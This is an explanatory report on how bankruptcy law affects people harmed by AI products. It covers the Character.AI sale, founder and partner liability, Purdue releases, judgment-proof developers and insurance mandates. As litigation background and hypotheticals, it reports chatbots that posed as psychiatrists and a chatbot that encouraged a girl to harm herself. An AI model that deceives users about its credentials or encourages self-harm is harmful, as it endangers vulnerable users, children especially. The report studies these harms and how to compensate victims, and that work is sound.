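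The Bankruptcy Code gives the states some leverage over sales of personal data. When a company wants to sell personal information in a way that its privacy policy forbids, § 363(b)(1) requires the court to consider the sale with help from a privacy ombudsman, and the court can approve it only if nobody has shown that it would violate other law. According to the attorneys general, Character.AI's policy told users that the company does not sell personal information.

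The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on November 18, Jones reports. The appointment was neither support for the sale nor opposition to it. Her job is to advise the court on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy, according to the North Carolina attorney general's statement in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). No similar official advises the court on whether a sale treats injured people fairly.

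The company replies that it isn't selling data to a data buyer. It says users' information will move with the app so that they can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy. The decision to leave out accounts of users under 18 meets part of the states' demands, but it doesn't help adults who discussed their health with a chatbot or children who registered as adults. The signed contract doesn't include the buyer's commitment, and it sets no privacy or safety rules for after the closing.

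The models are harder to separate from the children's data. The company says it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that deleting the chats doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from them. The states have therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data as well.

That could leave less money for the injured. If no buyer wanted the app without its models, the company would lose $24.7 million. With the hypothetical debts above, the injured would receive a total of $5 million instead of $21.5 million. A judge could reasonably accept that loss to protect millions of children's private conversations, but some of those children's parents would be among the people who received less.

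### Where each kind of liability goes

If both sales close, Character Technologies will own little apart from money to distribute. Because it has put substantially all its assets up for sale, it is unlikely to keep a real business running and will probably shut down without a discharge.

The sale price therefore largely determines what people can collect from the old company, and the sale order affects what they can collect from the buyer. The table assumes that the order includes the term on "user interactions" and that a court enforces it.

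| Liability | From the old company | From the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid settlement | A share of the sale money | Nothing |
| Pending suit over a chat before the filing | A share, if the claim succeeds | Nothing, unless poor notice defeats the order |
| Injury from a chat between filing and closing | Possibly full payment, as a cost of the case | Nothing, unless the order goes further than the law allows |
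| State penalty for past conduct | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Order to make the app safer | Little use once the app is sold | Compliance, if the state gets an order against the buyer |
| Injury from a chat after the closing | Probably nothing | Full damages, if the buyer is at fault and can pay |

The bankruptcy's effect on a settled suit depends on whether the family had already been paid. If an insurer paid, the family can normally keep the money. If the company paid from its own funds on or after July 14, within 90 days of the filing, the estate might try to recover the money under § 547, which covers some payments that favor one creditor over others. If nobody had paid, the family has an unsecured claim for the agreed sum and has probably given up the right to ask a jury for more.

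The automatic stay halts private suits against the company, but Pennsylvania and Kentucky can probably continue theirs to judgment. They are unlikely to collect penalties, because the company cannot pay even its higher-ranking debts in full. In a reorganization, Kentucky could have argued that a penalty for deceiving users was a fraud debt that survived the discharge, but the sale makes that argument nearly worthless.

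A court order may be more useful to the states than a penalty. Suppose Pennsylvania wins an order that bars the company's bots from posing as psychiatrists. The old company will no longer run bots, but Pennsylvania could ask the court to extend the order to the buyer, or sue the buyer if its bots do the same. The buyer's contract may keep extra duties out of the sale order, but it can't exempt the buyer from state laws that apply to every chatbot company.

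People who discover their injuries late are the least likely to be compensated. Suppose a girl used the app in 2025, and her parents learn only in 2028 that a chatbot had encouraged her to harm herself. Under the Third Circuit's *Grossman's* test, her claim arose when she used the app, so she had a right to share in the money from the sale, but by 2028 that money will probably be gone. Her family could argue that the sale order does not bind her because a blog post was not proper notice. The buyer would reply that her conversations were "user interactions" from before the closing, and that any claim against it as the old company's successor belonged to the bankruptcy estate.

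## Founders, executives, parent companies and investors

If the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt, someone hurt by the app could also seek compensation from parties other than the company and the app's buyer. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death named Google and the app's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, alongside Character Technologies. Defendants like these remain exposed after a company's bankruptcy only if they are themselves liable to the victims and the court cannot release them from that liability.

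### Limited liability and the ways around it

Shareholders normally risk only what they invested, a rule called limited liability. A venture fund that put $50 million into the invented developer loses that money, but the victims cannot collect from the fund the $847.5 million that a liquidation would leave unpaid. The same rule protects a parent company that owns every share.

Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts, but people are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves. The families in the earlier example could sue the chief executive who removed the suicide filter, because the executive made that decision personally. They would be unlikely to win against a director who never heard of the filter, and even less likely to win against an investor who only held shares.

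Courts can also disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They typically do this when an owner has treated the company's money as their own and it would be unjust to treat the owner and the company as separate. Delaware courts usually want to see fraud or something close to it. A founder who keeps separate accounts and follows the formalities is fairly safe from this, even if the company's product is very dangerous.

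A parent company can be liable for its own acts too. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case under the federal pollution cleanup law, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's cleanup costs just because it owns and controls the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. By the same logic, a parent could be liable if its own staff were careless in testing a subsidiary's chatbot and approving its release.

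### Google as a co-defendant

Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google before they founded Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google hired them back and licensed the startup's technology. Google was not the startup's parent company, though Dupré (2026) stresses the connection between them in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss Garcia's suit, which included claims of negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, AI Frontiers reported. The judge let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted the startup's wrongdoing. The case settled before any court decided whether either allegation was true, but the ruling suggests that a large partner can face liability for a startup's chatbot without owning the startup.

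A plaintiff who wins against the partner may not collect the whole award from it. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million for negligence, including $4 million for financial losses, and assigns the partner 20% of the fault. In Florida, where each defendant generally pays only its own share, the partner owes $2 million. In California, it owes all of the financial losses and 20% of the rest, or $5.2 million. The family must seek the remainder from the bankrupt developer, which pays a few cents on the dollar.

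Shareholders may also have to return money they took out. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate recover payments made in the two years before the filing if the company got too little in return and was insolvent or left with too little capital. According to news reports, Google's August 2024 deal with Character Technologies was worth about $2.7 billion, and much of the money went to buy out the startup's investors. The deal falls about two months outside § 548's two-year window. State law often allows four years, but the estate would still have to prove that the buyout left the company insolvent or short of capital, and § 546(e) protects some share buyouts that involve banks. Nobody has shown that Character Technologies was insolvent at the time of the deal.

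### What the company's discharge does for everyone else

Under § 524(e) of the Bankruptcy Code, discharging a debtor's debt does not release anyone else who owes it or protect anyone else's property from it. If a developer and its founder both owe a family $10 million and the developer reorganizes, the founder still owes the $10 million, less whatever the plan pays the family.

A creditor does not lose this right by supporting the company's plan. In *United States v. Stribling Flying Service Inc*, the federal government had voted for the Chapter 11 plan of companies whose debts the Kimballs had personally guaranteed. The Kimballs argued that the vote barred the government from suing them. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument and noted that they had not even cited § 524(e).

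The section also leaves creditors free to bring veil-piercing claims. The private jet company NetJets sued Stephen Perlman and his trust over debts of RS Air, a company that had received a discharge, arguing that they and RS Air were really the same. Faris (2023), writing for the Ninth Circuit's Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, explained that the bar on collecting from the debtor does not "extinguish the debt or protect any other entity". The law firm Pillsbury reports that NetJets had therefore not violated RS Air's discharge.

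In Delaware, such a claim may belong to the bankruptcy estate under the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Emoral*, and the estate can then settle it for all creditors. The Ninth Circuit held in *Ahcom v. Smeding* (2010) that under California law each creditor keeps the claim. A family with strong evidence against a founder would usually prefer the California rule, because it would not have to share what it wins with other creditors.

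### What the Sacklers tried to buy

For decades, some courts approved third-party releases despite § 524(e). These are terms in a bankruptcy plan that free an owner or other outsider from victims' claims. The Supreme Court ended most of them in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024).

The Sackler family owned and controlled Purdue Pharma, which made the addictive painkiller OxyContin. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue*, the family's share of company revenue rose from about 15% a year to about 70% after 2007, and they received about $11 billion in all. Purdue filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in 2019. The Sacklers did not file, but offered the estate $4.325 billion over ten years if the plan released them from all present and future opioid claims, including the claims of people who refused the release.

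The bankruptcy court approved the plan, but a district court rejected it. The Sacklers then added $1.675 billion, and the Second Circuit reinstated the plan. The family would have paid at most $6 billion and kept the rest of its fortune.

In return, the Sacklers would have gotten more than bankruptcy gives people who surrender their assets. The release covered claims for fraud and willful injury, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma LP*. If they had filed for bankruptcy themselves, § 523(a) would have kept them liable for such debts. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the family wanted to pay less than the Code "ordinarily requires" and get more than it "normally permits", as quoted in JURIST's *US Supreme Court strikes down controversial bankruptcy provision shielding Sackler family* (2024).

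The Court ruled against the releases by five votes to four. The plan's supporters relied on § 1123(b)(6), which lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision" consistent with the Code. Gorsuch read that phrase in light of the items listed before it, which all concern the debtor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), he also argued that the Code reserves discharge for debtors, that Congress had expressly allowed such releases only in asbestos cases, and that nobody had found an example from before 1978.

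### Whether victims lose from the ruling

Kavanaugh (2024), dissenting in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L. P.*, argued that the victims themselves wanted the deal. More than 95% of the creditors who voted were in favor of the plan. Without the Sacklers' money, the victims would probably have received nothing, because Purdue alone was worth about $1.8 billion and the federal government held a $2 billion claim that ranked ahead of everyone else's. The plan, which included that money, would have distributed about $7 billion. Individual victims would have shared $700 million to $750 million of this, receiving between $3,500 and $48,000 each.

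Kavanaugh thought suing the Sacklers was a poor alternative. The bankruptcy judge, who had heard 41 witnesses over six days, found weaknesses in the victims' legal theories and doubted that anyone could collect from the family's foreign assets and trusts. If any plaintiffs did win, the first to do so might take money that would otherwise have gone to all the victims.

Kavanaugh also worried that suits against the Sacklers could deplete Purdue's estate, because Purdue had agreed in 2004 to indemnify them, which meant covering their legal bills and damages. The same problem could arise with an AI startup, since startups commonly indemnify their founders and directors. Credit Slips' *Purdue Pharma Decision* (2024) responded that § 502(e) disallows an indemnification claim while it is still contingent.

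The reply is mostly right. If a founder pays a family $10 million and then claims reimbursement, the founder's claim largely replaces the family's, so the total owed barely changes. As an unsecured creditor, the founder also recovers only a few cents on the dollar. Legal costs could still add to the claims, but that is a much smaller problem than an emptied estate.

Kavanaugh's prediction about victims' compensation looks wrong so far. He quoted a warning that without releases there would be "no viable path to any victim recovery". Instead, the Sacklers agreed to pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and creditors could keep their right to sue the family if they accepted a smaller payment, according to Claims Journal (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reported that more than 99% of voting creditors supported the new plan.

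| Plan | Sacklers pay | Set aside for individual victims | A victim who refuses the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the Supreme Court | $5.5bn to $6bn | $700m to $750m | Loses the claim anyway |
| In effect since May 2026 | About $6.5bn | About $850m | Can sue, but gets a smaller payment |

Judge Sean Lane confirmed the new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's announcement, *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. The plan provides about $7.4 billion in cash. Under the schedule in KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*, Purdue pays $900 million immediately and the family pays about $2.9 billion by May 2029. In October 2026, Lane refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, and the proceeds will go toward the settlement (Colliander 2026, *Sacklers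 lyxvilla ska säljas*).

The victims did wait almost two years longer, and much of the family's money will arrive in the 2030s. Purdue's creditors also had unusual bargaining power, because every state supported them and the family they were negotiating with was worth billions. Forty families seeking compensation from a founder whose wealth was mostly shares in the failed startup might get no offer.

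### What consent requires now

An AI developer's bankruptcy plan can no longer free its founders, or a partner in Google's position, from the claims of a family that does not consent. Ordinary investors lose less from the ruling, because limited liability already protects them.

A plan can still settle the company's own claims against its insiders. Suppose a founder took $200 million out of the company before it filed for bankruptcy. The right to recover that money belongs to the estate, so a judge can approve a $60 million settlement even if some victims object.

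The Supreme Court left open what counts as consent to a release, and whether a plan could impose one on victims it pays in full, as O'Melveny's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P. and the Future of Nonconsensual Third-Party Releases* (2024) explains. The main dispute is whether a creditor who stays silent has consented. Some plans release outsiders only from the claims of creditors who tick a box to agree, while others bind every creditor who doesn't tick a box to refuse.

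In August 2024 Judge Lopez, who handled the Alex Jones case in Houston, approved the second method in *Robertshaw*. A month later Judge Goldblatt took a stricter view in Delaware, in the bankruptcy of the mushroom grower Smallhold. He held that creditors had consented if they voted and left the refusal box empty, but not if they ignored the ballot. Judges were still grappling with the *Purdue* ruling in September 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

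Goldblatt's approach is much better for chatbot users. A company could email millions of them a long legal notice, and nearly all would ignore it. Treating that silence as agreement to release the founders would bring back most of what *Purdue* forbade. Children are a further problem because they generally cannot give up an injury claim without an adult acting for them and, often, a court's approval.

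### Moving the liabilities into a new company

A healthy company can try to get the benefits of bankruptcy without itself filing. Texas law lets a company divide into two and choose which one gets each asset and debt. In the Texas two-step, one new company takes the business, and the other takes the lawsuits and files for bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson tried to move claims that its talc products caused cancer into a subsidiary's bankruptcy. In October 2021 its consumer subsidiary divided, and a new company, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities and the right to draw up to about $61.5 billion from Johnson & Johnson and the rest of the consumer business. LTL filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy two days later, which halted about 38,000 lawsuits.

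The Third Circuit ordered the case dismissed in January 2023. It held that a Chapter 11 filing must be in good faith, which requires financial distress, and that LTL was not in distress because it could draw on $61.5 billion. LTL gave up part of that funding and filed again about two hours after the dismissal took effect. A New Jersey bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case too.

Johnson & Johnson then tried again in Texas, where another new subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in September 2024 with a proposed settlement worth roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. Judge Lopez rejected the plan in March 2025. He found serious defects in the voting, including votes that lawyers had cast for thousands of clients without proper authority, and he held that the plan's releases of outsiders from liability were too broad and not truly consensual. The company said it would return to fighting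 the claims in ordinary courts.

The maneuver has worked better in the Fourth Circuit, which includes North Carolina. The paper company Georgia-Pacific moved its asbestos liabilities into a company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy there in 2017. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order protecting Georgia-Pacific itself from asbestos suits during the case. In August 2025, after claimants had waited almost eight years, the court rejected an argument that the case should end because Bestwall could pay its debts.

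An AI developer would gain less than Georgia-Pacific hoped to. An asbestos bankruptcy can end with a § 524(g) trust and an order that also protects the parent, but *Purdue* rules out such an order for AI harms unless the victims agree. If the parent gives the new company enough to pay everyone, the new company may not be in financial distress. If it gives too little, creditors can challenge the division as a fraudulent transfer, a transaction that unfairly puts assets beyond their reach. Still, a delay of several years could be worth a lot to a developer facing families who need money now.

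### A thinly funded subsidiary from the start

A developer can avoid having to move debts later by putting risky work in a subsidiary from the start. Suppose a parent worth $50 billion creates a subsidiary with $5 million to run a risky AI agent, and the agent causes $1 billion of damage. If the courts treat the two companies as legally separate, the victims get at most half a cent on the dollar, and the parent does not need a bankruptcy discharge.

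Courts have long disagreed about whether owners are liable for harm caused by a company they set up with few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. After a cab hit a pedestrian, New York's highest court held that the division alone was not enough to make the owner liable. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a case over a girl's drowning in a public pool, California's Supreme Court treated the pool company's having almost no assets as a reason to hold its owners liable. Courts often apply the law of the state where the company was formed, so a parent can usually avoid the California rule by forming its subsidiary in another state.

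The plan is weaker when the parent trains and tests the agent, because victims can then sue the parent for its own carelessness or as the supplier of a defective component, much as Garcia sued Google. To shield the parent from these claims, the subsidiary would have to do that work itself. A company with $5 million cannot buy the computing power to train a leading model, but it can adapt an open-weight model and run it as an agent. The plan therefore works better for companies that deploy models than for those that train the largest ones.

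*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that each AI agent, or group of agents, act through an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. The A-corp would hold its own money and could lose it in a lawsuit, which is supposed to give the AIs a reason to avoid causing harm. That incentive depends on how much money the company has, because an A-corp with $10,000 loses the same $10,000 whether the judgment is for $20,000 or $20 million. Arbel and colleagues would also allow owners to be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, which would often matter more to victims than the company's own funds.

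### Founders who file for themselves

A founder who owes damages personally can also file for bankruptcy. Unlike a company, an individual can get a Chapter 7 discharge, but must first give up all property the law does not exempt. Under either Chapter 7 or Chapter 11, the discharge does not erase a founder's debts of the kinds listed in § 523(a). Norberg groups § 523(a)(4) with the exceptions for fraud and willful injury as exceptions for bad acts. It covers embezzlement and certain breaches of trust, so it could apply to a founder who stole from the company, but it would rarely help injured users.

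Bankruptcy still releases founders from debts for recklessness, but they may lose their home first. Texas and Florida let debtors keep a home of almost any value, but § 522(q) limits that protection to $214,000 if the debtor owes damages for reckless misconduct that killed or seriously injured somebody in the previous five years. Suppose a founder in Austin has a $12 million house and $3 million of other assets, and owes a $40 million judgment for recklessly causing two deaths. The limit could increase what the families receive from $3 million to nearly $15 million, before costs, and bankruptcy would release the founder from the remaining $25 million.

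Under *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), a debtor can remain liable after bankruptcy even for fraud that someone else committed. Kate and David Bartenwerfer renovated a San Francisco house and sold it to Kieran Buckley, who discovered defects they had not disclosed. David had committed the fraud, and the courts accepted that Kate neither knew nor had reason to know of it. Kate argued in the *Bartenwerfer Opening Brief* (2022) that the fraud exception to bankruptcy discharge applies only to debtors who commit fraud themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the wording of the exception does not specify who must have committed the fraud.

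The Bartenwerfer ruling decides only whether an existing debt survives bankruptcy. State law must first make the innocent person liable for the fraud, and Justice Sotomayor stressed in a separate opinion that the Bartenwerfers were business partners. Shareholders of a corporation, by contrast, are not automatically liable for each other's fraud, so the ruling poses little risk to most startup founders.

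People who never form a company face more risk. Suppose two students sell an AI dosing tool together and split the profits. The law treats them as partners even if they have signed nothing. If one of them lies to a clinic about the tool's tests and the clinic loses $2 million, both owe the money and neither can discharge it in bankruptcy, even if the other knew nothing about the lie. If they had incorporated before the first sale, the innocent student would normally have owed nothing.

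## Harm that exceeds what the company owns

Victims sue founders and partners to get money that the company doesn't have. In the invented developer's liquidation, victims fail to recover $847.5 million of their compensatory damages. None of that loss comes from a discharge, because a company that liquidates does not get one. Victims lose $700 million because the developer did $1 billion of harm and owned only $300 million. They lose the other $147.5 million because lenders, lawyers and suppliers take part of that $300 million.

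A discharge reduces what victims recover only if the company stays in business and later earns enough to have paid them more. Otherwise, there is no more money for them to collect. The bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said "If the money is gone, the money is gone" about oilfield pollution in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), and the same applies to AI.

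### Shavell's model

A person or company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that the threat of liability gives someone with $30,000 no more reason to prevent an accident with $100,000 in damages than one with $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

In the simplest version of the model, a company has assets A and may cause an accident that does harm H. It is strictly liable, so it must pay even if it was careful. The company spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)·H. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so it tries to minimize x + p(x)·min(A, H), where min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H.

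If a company's assets are at least as large as the harm it could cause, its own expected losses equal the expected harm, and it takes the right amount of care. If the possible harm is larger, the company spends too little on care. With $300 million of assets and $1 billion of possible harm, it stops spending when another dollar of care would reduce its own expected losses by only a dollar, although that dollar would prevent $3.33 of expected harm.

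Suppose a developer can choose among four levels of spending on safety, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm:

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to society | Cost to a developer with $300m | Cost to a developer with $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100m | $30m | $10m |
| $10m | 5% | $60m | $25m | $15m |
| $30m | 2% | $50m | $36m | $32m |
| $45m | 1% | $55m | $48m | $46m |

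Society does best if the developer spends $30 million. A developer with $300 million spends $10 million, and one with $100 million spends nothing. Abolishing the discharge for companies would not change any figure in the table.

Limited assets also lead companies to launch products they shouldn't. If the product is worth $40 million before the costs of care and accidents, the developer with $300 million expects to gain $15 million, while society as a whole loses $20 million.

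The problem is milder under negligence, which is the basis of most claims against AI developers. A developer that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens, so taking care saves it more money than under strict liability. If courts set the standard at $30 million of spending, a developer will meet it only if it has at least $400 million of assets. Under strict liability, it would spend that much only if it had at least about $667 million.

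The model counts only what a company owns today. Trout (2025) objects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this leaves out future profits and everything else that managers would hate to lose. This criticism is fair for a promising startup, whose founders may expect to become billionaires. The model fits better when a company is running out of money. It may understate the problem in a subchapter V bankruptcy, where the owners can keep the company without paying for most of the harm.

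### Evidence from polluting companies

The best evidence on whether limited assets make companies careless comes from industries that pollute. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their assets could cover. Insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety record. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for accidents, the requirement should have changed their behavior the most.

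Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably in the two years after the change, while large drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from the small drillers with the worst records leaving the market. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and that some of the rest may have cost society more than it was worth.

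Protecting parent companies from liability can lead their subsidiaries to pollute more. The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling made it harder to hold parents liable for their subsidiaries' pollution in parts of the country where courts had been stricter with parents. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with others, before and after the ruling. Stronger protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries did not seem to produce more, but they invested less in pollution control. Akey and Appel traced the increase mainly to subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts.

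Companies also become more careless as bankruptcy approaches. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) followed roughly 350 US firms that held water pollution permits and later filed for bankruptcy. As they neared bankruptcy, they exceeded their permitted limits 50% more often. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* also reports that serious violations rose by 80%.

After the firms filed, their pollution fell back to its earlier level and typically stayed there even after they left bankruptcy. Ohlrogge's explanation is that shareholders of a nearly insolvent company have little left to lose, while the creditors who gain influence after the filing still have something to lose. A simpler explanation is that such firms run short of cash for maintenance until a filing gives them relief from their debts. Both may be true, and either way, the most dangerous period for an AI developer's users may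 be the months before it files, when it is deciding whether it can still afford a safety team.

Companies can also sell their riskiest property to a buyer who cannot pay for the damage it causes. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) describes a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely than other idle wells to have been sealed five years later, and wells held by small firms were especially unlikely to be sealed. Owners tend to sell their least valuable wells, so the sale may not explain the whole difference. An AI company could similarly sell an old, troublesome chatbot to a buyer with few assets.

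These effects are large enough to matter, but none suggests that companies with limited assets give up on safety altogether. Permits and inspections limit how careless polluters can be. AI developers face fewer such checks, so limited assets might affect their conduct more.

### Small developers and the largest ones

A small developer can be judgment-proof after a single injury. If a startup with $2 million loses a $10 million wrongful-death case, the family can collect at most 20 cents on the dollar, and less if other creditors are also paid.

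Software makes this problem worse because one mistake can reach every user. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) points out that small companies can offer automated legal advice to thousands of people at little cost, but their assets might not cover even a fraction of the losses from a systematic error. If a tool gives 3,000 users the wrong filing deadline and each loses $5,000, the company owes $15 million. A human lawyer who made the same mistake might have harmed a few dozen clients.

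Trout concluded that the largest developers (Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) could almost certainly survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout thought many startups plausibly could not, with the possible exception of Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, because it might be able to raise more money.

Trout used figures from 2025. The leading startups have grown quickly since then, and the biggest could probably now survive a $20 billion liability as well.

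Only a catastrophe would make the largest developers judgment-proof. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that killed a million people, the harm could run to many trillions of dollars. Trout puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. No bankruptcy rule could produce enough money to compensate the victims, so only remedies that make the catastrophe less likely are useful.

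### Requiring developers to carry insurance

The less a company owns relative to the harm it could cause, the less reason it has to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

A mandate can also correct the incentive to take too little care. Suppose the developer in the table must insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected harm. The premium is $50 million if the developer spends $10 million on care, but only $20 million if it spends $30 million. The developer now faces the same total costs as society and chooses to spend $30 million.

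However, this works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it cannot, it must charge the same premium whatever the developer spends on safety, and the developer will save money by spending nothing. In that case, compulsory insurance makes the product more dangerous than it was when the developer risked its own $300 million. An insurer can easily check that a chatbot has a suicide filter, but will find it much harder to check whether staff investigate early warning signs.

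The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this requirement, like compulsory insurance, may keep companies with few assets out of the market even when their products would be worth having. Insurance is usually less restrictive. A startup with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 million of harm might afford a premium somewhat above $100,000, but it could not set aside $100 million.

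A requirement that is too low achieves little. Oil companies must post bonds to guarantee money for sealing their wells, but ProPublica has described how bonds that are too low give companies little reason to clean up before they go bankrupt. One company, Remnant, left 401 wells across New Mexico. At the NBER's typical cost of $20,000 to $180,000 a well, sealing them all would cost about $8 million to $72 million.

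Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, argues against a broad insurance mandate with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions, from a highly rated insurer that is not a captive.

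The insurance is meant mainly to prevent harm. Trout thinks competition leads the largest developers to neglect rare disasters, even though they could pay for most of them. Safety research also helps rivals who did not fund it, and young companies tend to be overconfident. A single specialized insurer covering the whole frontier industry would have a reason to pay for research and inspections, because it would bear the losses whichever developer caused them.

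Developers would have trouble finding insurers to sell the policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power operators did. If developers refused, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

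The broad mandate that Trout rejects would be more useful to people injured by ordinary products. A mandate for frontier developers would not cover the startup described earlier, which forty families sued for $400 million and which could pay them about 1 cent on the dollar. A $100 million policy would pay the families at least 25 cents on the dollar if it covered their injuries.

### What the policies leave out

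That condition may be hard to meet. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far. But few policies mention AI, so an insurer can dispute a claim. Courts usually interpret ambiguous terms in the customer's favor, and insurers have responded by writing more AI exclusions. In late 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, was preparing an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies.

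Existing insurance policies already exclude most catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion would apply if an AI agent shut down a power grid.

Policies also limit the payout for a single error, no matter how many people sue over it. If an insurer persuaded a court that one design flaw caused all forty families' losses, a limit of $5 million per claim would leave each family $125,000.

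Standard general liability policies also exclude injury that the customer "expected or intended", and California law bars insurers from paying for a customer's willful acts. So the injury debts most likely to survive bankruptcy, those for deliberate harm, are the ones no insurer will pay. The hospital that lost $8 million to the startup selling ransom software could keep pursuing the debt, but it would have to collect from the criminals themselves.

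The startup that released its companion chatbot despite predicting about ten serious injuries a month could probably discharge the resulting debts. Its insurer might also refuse to pay the victims, arguing that the startup expected the injuries. Many courts would reject that argument unless the startup was practically certain of the harm, but the insurer could still delay payment for years by making it.

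### Paying injured people before lenders

Congress could also give victims a larger share of what the company owns. *The Unsecured Creditor's Bargain* (1994), by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, argues that people who never agreed to become creditors should be paid before secured lenders. A bank can investigate a developer, charge for the risk or refuse to lend, but a pedestrian hit by the developer's delivery robot has no such options.

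Under US shipping law, someone injured by the negligent operation of a ship generally has a lien on the ship that ranks ahead of the mortgage, and banks still offer ship mortgages.

If the invented developer's victims ranked ahead of its lenders but behind the costs of the case, they would receive $280 million, or 28 cents on the dollar. The lenders and suppliers would get nothing. A weaker rule that put victims ahead of suppliers but behind lenders would give them $180 million. Insurance can do more because it adds money instead of dividing up the same $300 million:

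| Rule | Victims receive | Cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, no insurance | $152.5m | 15 |
| Victims ahead of suppliers only | $180m | 18 |
| $100m policy, present ranking | $250m | 25 |
| Victims ahead of lenders | $280m | 28 |
| $500m policy, present ranking | $632m | 63 |
| $500m policy, victims ahead of lenders | $780m | 78 |

The insurance figures depend on the policy covering the harm and paying only the victims' compensatory damages, and they exclude the premium. At the top of Trout's price range, a $500 million policy would cost $50 million. If the developer paid that from its assets, the victims would still receive about $596 million under the present ranking.

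The main objection to putting victims first is that lenders would charge more or stop lending. In the example, the lenders lose their whole $100 million. If they put the chance of such a disaster at 2% a year, they would want about 2 percentage points more interest. A startup that could not afford the extra interest might never release a useful product.

Borrowing costs after the *Apex Oil* ruling give some idea of the size of this effect. The courts held that a cleanup order survived reorganization, which in effect put the cleanup ahead of lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares heavy polluters with lighter ones, all with an above-average risk of default for their industry. After the ruling, the heavy polluters' interest rates rose by 27.7% more than the lighter polluters'. On an average rate of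 about 3.1%, that is less than 1 percentage point, but it came to $54 million a year for a typical firm in the group. The spread on their bank loans (the margin above a benchmark rate) rose by 25.4% more.

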